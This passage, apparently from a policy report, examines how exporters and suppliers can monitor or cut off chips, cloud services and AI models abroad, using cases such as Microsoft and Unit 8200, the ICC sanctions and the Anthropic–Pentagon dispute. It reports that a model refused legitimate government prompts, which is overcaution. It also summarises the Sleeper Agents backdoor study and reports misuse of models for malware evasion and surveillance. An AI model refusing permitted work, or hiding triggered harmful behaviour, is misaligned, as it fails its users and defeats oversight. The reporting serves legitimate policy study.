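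The UAE is not among the five added countries, so neither the new country licence nor the reports linked to the American exclusion apply to G42. BIS would therefore receive regular reports on a shipment to Microsoft in Malaysia but might not receive them on a shipment to G42 in Abu Dhabi, which could make a violation there harder for BIS to notice.

### Reactions from industry and the host countries

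NVIDIA warned customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Two weeks later, it made location software compulsory for some of them, but the software would do little to reduce this risk because it does not identify their clients. The rule already applies, though companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it.

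Two Singaporean ministries responded that they were studying the details, talking to affected companies and exploring ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access". They also said that Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with the country to evade other countries' export controls. Garekar expects a two-tier market there, in which local operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. This would hurt Singapore, because an honest local company would have to wait for chips that its American competitor could receive at once.

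Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the case of the server maker Supermicro. Washington is asking host countries to look harder at their data centres, so it would be wise to answer their questions too. Singaporean investigators can enter a local office and seize its records, but they may need American evidence to know which records matter.

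Malaysia has more at stake, with nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and new data centres. He said Malaysia was particularly exposed. A fall in demand seems likely, at least in the short term, because Chinese companies are among the biggest customers for such computing.

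The minister replied under some pressure. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia would have had good reason to comply even if it thought the rule unfair.

But on 12 November, four days before Washington announced the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that the government was considering a law to let it monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). This law appears to be separate from a planned data centre bill that deals mainly with energy and water, which is expected to reach the cabinet in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026).

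Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that the chip law would use electricity consumption to look for smuggling, and warns that variations in chips' real power use and a lack of physical audits could undermine it. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts at full load, a site with 10,000 chips would draw up to 14 megawatts. If the owner secretly sold 800 of them, the maximum would fall by about 1.1 megawatts, or 8%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. If 50,000 chips were missing, roughly the gap in Megaspeed's case, the shortfall would be about 70 megawatts, which a regulator with accurate meter readings should be able to spot.

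Electricity readings would be cheap to collect and would reveal very little about customers' work. But they could not help Malaysia with the new American rule, because a chip uses the same amount of power whether the customer is from Beijing or Kuala Lumpur. The Malaysian government would also need the operators' records to find out who the customers are. It has not yet announced whether the law would give it access to those records or whether it would share what it learned with the US government.

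## Cloud regions run by foreign companies

A cloud region is a group of nearby data centres that one provider runs as a unit and rents out over the network. Because the provider runs the data centres itself, it already has the customer records and electricity meters, and it can turn customers off. The buildings and many of the staff may be local even if the provider is foreign. Hugh Milward, a vice-president of Microsoft in Britain, reassured MPs in February 2026 that the company's infrastructure there "is not on wheels", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). But a provider can cut off a country's ministries without moving any servers.

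### What the provider controls

- **Hardware.** The provider owns the servers and decides who may enter the building. Customers rent time on machines they never see.
- **Administration.** The provider's engineers run the software that creates, moves and deletes customers' virtual machines (shares of a server that behave like separate computers). They can often do this from another country.
- **Updates.** The provider changes the software underneath its customers' work whenever it likes. The owner of a chip can at least refuse an update.
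- **Accounts.** Every user logs in through an identity system. Closing one account locks out one person, and cancelling a subscription can stop a whole organisation's services.

A company that runs a cloud region abroad already knows where its machines are, so it has no need for location checks. Reading customers' content takes an extra step, which encryption can make much harder.

### What encryption hides

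Cloud providers usually encrypt stored data but hold the keys themselves. A cautious customer can keep the master key on its own equipment, outside the cloud. Suppose the tax ministry in the imagined data centre does this and then opens a file of tax returns:

1. The cloud has the file in encrypted form, together with the data key that opens it. The data key is itself encrypted with the ministry's master key.
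2. The cloud sends the encrypted data key to the ministry's key server.
3. The key server checks the request, decrypts the data key and sends it back.
4. The cloud decrypts the file in its memory, does the work and discards the data key.

If someone steals a disk, or a foreign court orders the provider to hand over the stored file, they get only scrambled data. But at step 4 the provider's machine has both the readable file and its key, so an operator who altered the software could keep a copy. The ministry could avoid this by decrypting files only on its own computers, but then the cloud could store the files without being able to search them or run an AI model on them.

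Confidential computing closes much of this gap. The processor encrypts its working memory, and the ministry's key server releases a key only after attestation confirms which software is running. But the ministry then has to trust the processor's maker, which is probably American too.

| What the provider could learn or do | With customer-held keys | With confidential computing as well |
|---|---|---|
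| Read stored files | No | No |
| Read data during processing | Yes, with some effort | Not unless the hardware has a flaw |
| See the customer's name, bills, hours and volume of traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Stop the service | Yes | Yes |

Encryption protects a buyer fairly well against spying but hardly at all against the provider cutting off access. It also limits what the provider can find out about misuse.

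### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The project reportedly began in 2022 and collected millions of calls a day. The archive, kept in the Netherlands, held as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner.

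Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. After interviewing dozens of employees and checking documents, it announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). It admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, but the phone calls were on Microsoft's servers.

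Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again, and on 25 September it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that the reviewers had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said they had never opened the ministry's content and had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

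Those records could confirm the Guardian's reporting, but they had not been enough for Microsoft to discover the activity itself, even though it owned the machines, knew the customer and sent the bills. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments. The case is the best evidence so far on usage audits in the cloud, and it suggests that customer records and meter readings reveal little about the purpose of a lawful customer's work.

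Staff at Microsoft's headquarters may also have known less than those in Israel. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report that the company investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the subsidiary's head left in May 2026 and that Microsoft France took over its management. An exporting state that relies on a company's access therefore depends on the employees closest to the customer, whose loyalties may be divided.

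The shutdown came too late to achieve much. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that Israeli military officials told local media they had backed up the data beforehand and that the shutdown did no operational damage. The officials had a reason to play it down, but the Guardian's sources also believed that the archive had left the Netherlands in early August, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week requires an average transfer rate of more than 100 gigabits a second, so the transfer should have been obvious in Microsoft's traffic records. The sources said Unit 8200 planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not comment.

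Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, left the findings unchanged and added that the ministry had had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. The company promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, clearer guidance for staff, and a channel for anonymous reports. These measures depend on people asking questions or speaking up, and they give Microsoft no new technical way to detect misuse. That is understandable, because stronger monitoring would expose every other customer as well. In its *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, the campaign group Access Now complained that the company had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which were still running.

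Journalists, employees and investors put pressure on Microsoft, and no government is known to have ordered the cut-off. The cut-off lost Microsoft some business. The Decoder reports that the ministry's IT units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wants a smaller Microsoft contract when the current one comes up for renewal at the end of 2026. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres inside Israel to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach. Berger expects security agencies elsewhere to become more cautious about foreign providers if such cut-offs become common. That seems right, although providers would have little reason to write terms they never enforced.

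### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

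Microsoft disputed this, saying in a statement to Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. Smith told reporters the same, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The two versions are partly compatible, because Khan could lose an account while the court kept its contract, but they differ on who closed the account.

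Milward told MPs in February 2026 that the decision was the ICC's, since the court can switch its own users on and off, just as Parliament can. But Microsoft then asked for the record of this evidence to be changed, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, so Milward's answer is poor evidence about who decided.

Who closed the account matters less to other buyers than it might seem. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* explains that American companies that provide services to a sanctioned person risk large fines, and that individuals risk up to 20 years in prison. If the court did close the account itself, it knew that its main software supplier could not safely keep serving the prosecutor. One of the MPs, Charlie Maynard, applied the case to Britain: "he was cut off, and this could happen to us."

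The whole court has faced this threat since 9 October 2026, when Washington put the ICC itself on its sanctions list. Lee's *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that American companies have six months to wind up their business with the court. Quell's *'Piece by piece'* (2026) includes technology companies among them. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) instead reports a 180-day licence for activities that keep the court running and an exemption for information technology services. American cloud providers can probably keep serving the court after early April 2027 if the exemption outlasts the 180 days, but otherwise they will have to stop.

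The State Department said the 180 days would give the court's member countries time to make progress on American concerns, so the deadline is itself a form of pressure. Anderson (2026) calls it an ultimatum in *US sanctions against the ICC*. Washington objected to the court's cases and used the services as a convenient way to put pressure on it, although nobody had accused Khan or the court of misusing email or cloud storage.

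The court will find it hard to leave its American suppliers. It announced in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, open-source software from a German public company, but its evidence systems will be harder to replace. The prosecutor's office manages evidence with RelativityOne, from a Chicago company, under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million, and stores that evidence with another American firm. Even before the court-wide sanctions, its staff were backing up evidence in case Microsoft withdrew. Suppliers may also cut off more than the law requires, because the rules are vague and the penalties severe. The Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent this.

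### Eight days without Outlook at Nayara Energy

In the third dispute, the pressure came from the European Union rather than the supplier's own government. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, owns about 49% of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 as part of a package against Russian oil. Four days later, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and the refiner's employees lost access to their email and Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging program.

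Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. It argued that Microsoft was keeping it from its own data and from products it had paid for, and that neither American nor Indian law required this. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, and Nayara dropped the case. Microsoft said only that it was in talks with the EU about continuity of service.

Microsoft, an American company, applied European sanctions to an Indian customer in India for eight days. It has a large business in Europe and presumably did not want to risk breaking EU law. Buyers who want to know which governments can give their cloud provider orders should therefore consider every large market where the provider operates, as well as its home country. Because the case ended early, no court decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to act.

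Nayara got its email back quickly, which shows that a customer backed by a court and a large government has some leverage. The suspension, like the sanctions on Khan, was based on who the customer was, and nobody alleged that Nayara had misused Microsoft's products.

### What American law can demand

Europeans who worry about American clouds usually mention the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. It grew out of a warrant that American investigators obtained in 2013 for emails Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court.

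Under the CLOUD Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever in the world the data is, so storing French data in France does not exempt it. Investigators still need legal process, normally a judge's warrant for the content of messages. A provider can ask the court to cancel a demand if complying would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act, such as Britain or Australia, and the customer is neither American nor living in the United States. Separate laws govern foreign intelligence surveillance.

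On 10 June 2025 a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. It asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. He said Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded but has to comply with valid ones.

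His answer caused a stir, but he could not honestly have given another, because a company cannot promise to disobey the law of its home country. The claim that it had never happened is harder to assess, since American courts can forbid providers to tell customers about a demand. Encryption keys held by the customer would help a good deal, because the Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they hand over, so a court might get only scrambled files.

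The CLOUD Act is also irrelevant to the disputes over Khan and Nayara, where sanctions ended the service. The Act lets investigators obtain data but gives them no power to end a service, so a buyer who encrypts everything to guard against it is as exposed to a cut-off as before.

### European remedies

European governments have tried several ways to keep American technology while reducing American control. The mildest is a region that an American company still owns but separates from the rest of its cloud. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026 and plans to spend €7.8 billion on it by 2040. Staff in the EU operate it. This makes casual access from abroad much harder, but the parent company is still in Seattle, so American courts and sanctions officials have authority over it.

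In a second approach, a European company runs the cloud using American software under licence. In France, Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu to offer Microsoft's services, and Thales set up S3NS to offer Google's. Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, offers Microsoft's services to the German public sector. The French government's security label for clouds, SecNumCloud, limits the stake of any single shareholder from outside the EU to 24% and the combined stake of all such shareholders to 39%. S3NS obtained the label in December 2025.

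With such a cloud, the American company no longer holds the customer records and accounts or handles the administration. It still supplies the updates, so S3NS's service would slowly deteriorate if the US government barred Google from providing them. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if that happened. The copy would help, but maintaining millions of lines of another company's code would be very hard.

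A disconnected installation goes further, because the customer runs the provider's software on machines at its own site, with no permanent link to the provider. Milward told MPs that Azure Local, for example, can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload". The customer has to buy enough machines for its busiest day, employ people to run them, bring in updates by hand, and do without many of the cloud's newer services. The provider cannot read the data or switch anything off remotely, as long as the software has no expiring licence, but it also has almost no chance to notice misuse.

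The most thorough remedy is to use a European provider with its own software, such as OVHcloud in France or STACKIT in Germany. This removes the American operator completely, but these providers offer fewer services and most of their AI chips are still American.

| Remedy | Supplier powers it removes | What the supplier keeps | Main cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate region, American owner | Routine administration from abroad | Updates, accounts, records, shutdown | Higher prices, fewer services |
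| European operator, American software | Administration, accounts, records | Updates | Higher prices, later features |
| Disconnected installation | All remote access | Future updates and repairs | Staff, spare machines, manual updates |
| European provider and software | All access by an American operator | Supply of the chips | Moving everything, a smaller choice |

The EU has meanwhile tried to define sovereignty for the cloud services it buys. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for a €180 million purchase of cloud services over six years. It rates providers from level 0 to level 4 on eight objectives, including ownership, exposure to foreign law, control of operations, and the origin of software and hardware. These ratings are a clear improvement on the word "sovereign", which every provider now uses. A ministry can, for instance, ask for strong protection against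 foreign law while knowingly accepting American chips. But the framework is a set of purchasing criteria, so it binds only providers that seek the Commission's contracts.

The EU's Data Act is binding and has applied since September 2025. Providers must let customers switch to a competitor on at most two months' notice, and from 12 January 2027 they may no longer charge for switching. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with European law. The Act helps customers who have time to switch providers, but it would have done little for Nayara, which had no notice. In April 2025 the Commission also announced a future Cloud and AI Development Act and a plan to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity. EU laws of this size commonly take two years or more to pass and apply, so buyers cannot count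 on this one yet.

Providers also make promises. Milward told MPs that Microsoft was willing to defend government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end". The promise has some value, since Microsoft fought the Dublin warrant for years. But the company might have to obey an order while it appealed, and a hospital cannot wait years for a ruling.

Many governments are not ready to use any of these remedies because they do not know how dependent they are. After a global Microsoft outage in November 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British Parliament's Science and Technology Committee, complained that the government could not say how much it spent on IT or with whom (*Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages*, 2026). The outage was apparently an accident, and accidents like it make an exit plan useful even to a country that fully trusts Washington.

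### Selling cloud access instead of chips

Some in Washington see the powers that worry Europeans as an advantage. The Institute for Progress (IFP) advised the Commerce Department to count American-operated cloud services as exports under its AI export programme, and ideally to prefer them to hardware sales for countries that are not close allies. The cloud region could be in the buyer's country or elsewhere.

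The think tank's main security argument is that an American operator can check who its customers are, record how they use the chips, and revoke their access. Exporters who sell the chips directly, it argues, "surrender both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders". It also gives commercial reasons. A cloud provider can serve a new country immediately from existing data centres, while building a new one may take years, and it can expand as demand grows. Customers who use its platform and applications are also harder for Chinese competitors to win over than customers who only buy chips, because a Chinese company can supply the software that runs on those chips.

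The argument is convincing on diversion. An American company that owns the building and employs the guards would have to lose the chips or conspire with smugglers for them to be diverted, whereas a shell company in Malaysia can simply resell them. The argument is also good on remote use by barred customers, because the operator has the records that the November rule depends on. BIS seems to agree, since it lets American companies in the five higher-risk countries avoid the new country licence.

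Monitoring by cloud operators is much less effective at detecting misuse by a lawful customer. Microsoft had all the advantages that IFP lists and still learned from a newspaper what Unit 8200 was storing. IFP reasonably claims only that operators can document "basic compute usage patterns", but those patterns would not have distinguished an archive of intercepted calls from a film library. Providers of AI models can monitor more closely because prompts pass through their own systems.

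The sovereignty reply draws on IFP's own text. IFP recommends the cloud partly because subscriptions tie commercial success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure", yet a few pages earlier it observes that "Most countries want American technology, but not American dependency". Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, which IFP says have good reason to hedge between Washington and Beijing, can read both statements, as well as the reports about Khan's mailbox. They will see the power to revoke access differently now that Washington has threatened to use it against a whole court. Milward answers that cutting off allies would be bad business for the United States. That is true and probably explains why cut-offs are rare, but it did not prevent the sanctions on the ICC.

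As a compromise, IFP proposes offering worried countries data centres on their own territory and confidential computing, which prevents the operator from reading a customer's data. These would reassure a buyer about spying. A local data centre also gives the host government some leverage, because it can send in its police or cut the power. But the government still could not log in to the machines if the American operator locked it out. Confidential computing also has a drawback for Washington, because the operator could not check what a suspicious customer is doing with its data.

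IFP's policy therefore makes the most sense in a country where the risk of smuggling is high and customers could manage without the service for a while. A start-up that loses its cloud account can rent from another provider, perhaps at a higher price, but a tax ministry or a hospital group can't switch overnight. They could reasonably insist on a disconnected installation or a local operator for their most important systems. These would need far fewer chips than a company that trains large models, so the exporting state would give up little by agreeing.

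## Models supplied as a service, on site or as downloads

The maker of an AI model can monitor its customers more closely than a cloud provider can. Microsoft stored Unit 8200's recordings without reading them, but a model has to process readable text, so whoever runs it can usually read the customer's questions too. The maker's access after an export depends mainly on whose machines run the model.

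### Three ways to deliver a model

Suppose the tax ministry in the imagined data centre wants a model to help its staff answer letters from taxpayers. It could subscribe to one that an American company hosts on its own servers. Every letter would then go to the company, which could log it, refuse to answer it, replace the model overnight or close the ministry's account.

The ministry could instead pay the maker to install the model on the ministry's own machines, which need no outside connection. Google has offered its Gemini models in this form since 2025. The letters would stay in the building, and the maker could change the model only by delivering a new version. Makers have to be careful about which customers they do this for, because a dishonest one might copy the weights.

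As a third option, the ministry could download an open-weight model, whose maker has published the weights for anyone to use. The maker might never learn that the ministry was using it. Most governments could afford the hardware. A B200 chip has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so six would be just enough to hold a one-terabyte model, and a standard server has eight.

| | Hosted by the maker | Installed on disconnected machines | Released as weights |
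|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read prompts and logs | The maker and the customer | The customer and any contractor that runs the machines | Whoever runs the model |
| Who can update it | The maker, at any time | The maker supplies new versions, and the customer decides whether to install them | Anyone can alter a copy |
| Who can restrict its use | The maker, with filters and account closures | The maker, through the contract and through training | The maker, through training, but users can often undo this |
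| What happens if the maker withdraws | The service stops | The model keeps working but gets no new versions | Existing copies keep working |

The middle column assumes that the installation has no expiring licence, which a buyer should check in the contract and the code.

### What the makers have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse of their hosted models and publish some of what they find. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators use detection tools, information from intelligence partners and public sources, then try to identify the user and ban the accounts.

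Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking spy targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The spy's AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did. In another, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes several more:

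- A subscriber in Mali built a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic concluded that the subscriber was a consultant working with the state intelligence service.
- A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.
- In five cases, working scientists sought help with biological research that could support weapons development.

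OpenAI's recent reports are mainly about propaganda. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, one of which produced comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company banned Russian accounts behind a fake research centre in Latin America, and Iranian accounts that had helped place almost 100 articles under invented names. OpenAI also passed information on both cases to the authorities.

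These findings are the best evidence so far that a supplier can detect misuse by customers it has already accepted. Microsoft learned much less about Unit 8200 from its business records, because they did not include the unit's content.

But nobody can calculate from the reports how much misuse the companies miss. Anthropic writes that its cases are the most notable it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Even in the reported cases, a company may see only part of the operation. The Russians in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to produce the propaganda itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some of these users switch between several companies' models, and each company sees only what they do with its own.

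Intentions are also hard to establish. One of Anthropic's biological cases involved a grant application for research at a military institute on making the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the result into a weapon. Outsiders cannot check such judgements because the evidence is in private conversations.

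The value of a ban varies too. The Malian system ran models on its own machines, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account. The Russian campaign in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had reached only small audiences, so stopping it probably prevented little. Banning spies while they are stealing data is worth more, although they can open new accounts.

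The Malian case also shows how monitoring can expose a buyer's activities. An American company worked out which intelligence service its customer served, then published a description of the customer's system. Any foreign ministry can see this, even if few people will sympathise with a surveillance system that bypassed a requirement for court orders.

Choosing a Chinese service does not necessarily avoid this. Anthropic says Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Some of the requests that Chinese companies relayed contained sensitive data, including, in one case, working passwords or keys from a Russian defence agency.

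### Country limits and data retention

Makers also decide where to offer their hosted models. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused to serve companies more than half owned by companies from countries it does not serve, such as China. The start-up with a parent company in Shenzhen would be refused wherever its office was.

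An ownership test works only if customers tell the truth about who they are. The Next Web reports that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. That averages five or six requests a day per account, so each account would have looked like an ordinary user's.

A buyer can reduce its exposure by negotiating how long the maker keeps its prompts. In 2025 OpenAI's standard terms for developers let it keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers it approved for "zero data retention" could opt out of this storage. A filter can still check each of their prompts as it arrives, but investigators have no stored record from which to piece together a campaign of abuse later.

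A 30-day log can miss the start of a long campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models, probably to train a rival model. The attempt had begun by early July. An investigator who opened a 30-day log on the day of publication would find no records from July except any that a filter had flagged and saved.

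Courts in the maker's country can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because The New York Times wanted evidence for a copyright case. The order ended that September and did not apply to customers with zero-retention agreements. A government worried about such orders should insist on zero retention or keep its prompts on its own machines.

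### The Pentagon's fear of its own supplier

The most detailed evidence about a maker's power over an installed model comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The sale was domestic, so no export rules applied and both sides could go to the same courts. But the buyer was a state with secrets to protect, and it raised fears that a foreign defence ministry might share.

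Since March 2025 the department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms of use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not drop those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

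Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's justification, warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared that the model might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's evidence against this, which the government did not rebut:

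- Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. A filter gives them risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the filter cannot block anything.
- Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model that it has delivered, and the model does not change by itself.
- To update the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement. The cloud companies and the department then test it before they approve it for use.
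- Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the two bans, which exist only in the contract.

The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and were left arguing that the government no longer trusted Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the administration had retaliated against the company for its criticism. She also doubted that the fear of sabotage was genuine. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Anthropic about the contract: "we are very close here".

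A security argument may partly conceal a dispute about something else, as it may have when China summoned NVIDIA over the H20. Whatever the motive, the technical evidence suggests that a disconnected installation can protect foreign buyers from both spying and sudden shutdown, even when the maker objects to what they are doing. This is a drawback for the exporting state, because the maker would be no more likely than anyone else to notice misuse.

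### Power over the next version

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs, and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that when Anthropic said it had no kill switch, the court answered that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version.

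In May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the opinion, told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and consider that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that his opinion also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

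The two rulings disagree less about the technology than they seem to. Anthropic cannot reach a model that it has delivered, but AI improves so fast that the department will soon want the next one, and Anthropic decides how to train it. Refusals can also occur without hostile intent. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix this.

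Testing before installation should catch most problems of this kind, and a buyer that dislikes a new version can keep the old one for a while. The majority gave little weight to such measures and accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

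The August ruling set aside one designation, but the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court likely to agree, but it had not decided by 20 November.

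The Pentagon took much longer than civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Treasury removed them within about a week. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until early September, and a government lawyer later said the Pentagon intended to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Hegseth had said the department had many other vendors. A smaller country with one installed model and a few engineers would probably find switching harder.

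A foreign buyer also has to consider the model maker's government. Before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government emergency powers over private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. The government might one day try to use similar powers to make a company add restrictions to the next version of a foreign customer's model, or withhold that version.

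### Doing without the maker's supervision

Open weights give a buyer the most freedom from the maker's supervision, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. These Chinese models have become popular even in the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting them because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the chairs' examples.

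The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The risk differs from that of a Chinese chatbot app, which sends users' questions to the company that runs it. If an American company runs downloaded weights on its own machines, the Chinese maker can't read the prompts or switch the model off.

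The weights themselves could still hide harmful behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A hostile maker could try the same with a trigger nobody thought to test. Like Crypto AG's weakened machines, such a model would need no suspicious connection to its maker. This is a reason to keep Chinese models away from power grids and military software, but it is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the published models.

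The warning that removal could take years is plausible for companies that have trained their own versions of a Chinese model and built products around them. A company that only uses one to summarise documents could probably replace it in weeks.

The chairs also recommended building up American open models. These could win back customers who distrust China, but their American makers would retain no more access to them than Chinese makers now have to theirs. If an exporting state makes supervision too burdensome, the customers it most wants to monitor will switch to free, unsupervised models. Monitoring hosted models therefore works best while they are clearly better than downloadable ones.

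### What export law covers

American law now restricts models much less than chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled the weights of the most powerful models, unless their makers had published them. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS had already said it would not enforce the rule, so removing this control in November 2026 changed little in practice. An American company that wants to install its model in a foreign ministry must still obey sanctions and the general limits on end users, but it no longer needs a special licence for the weights.

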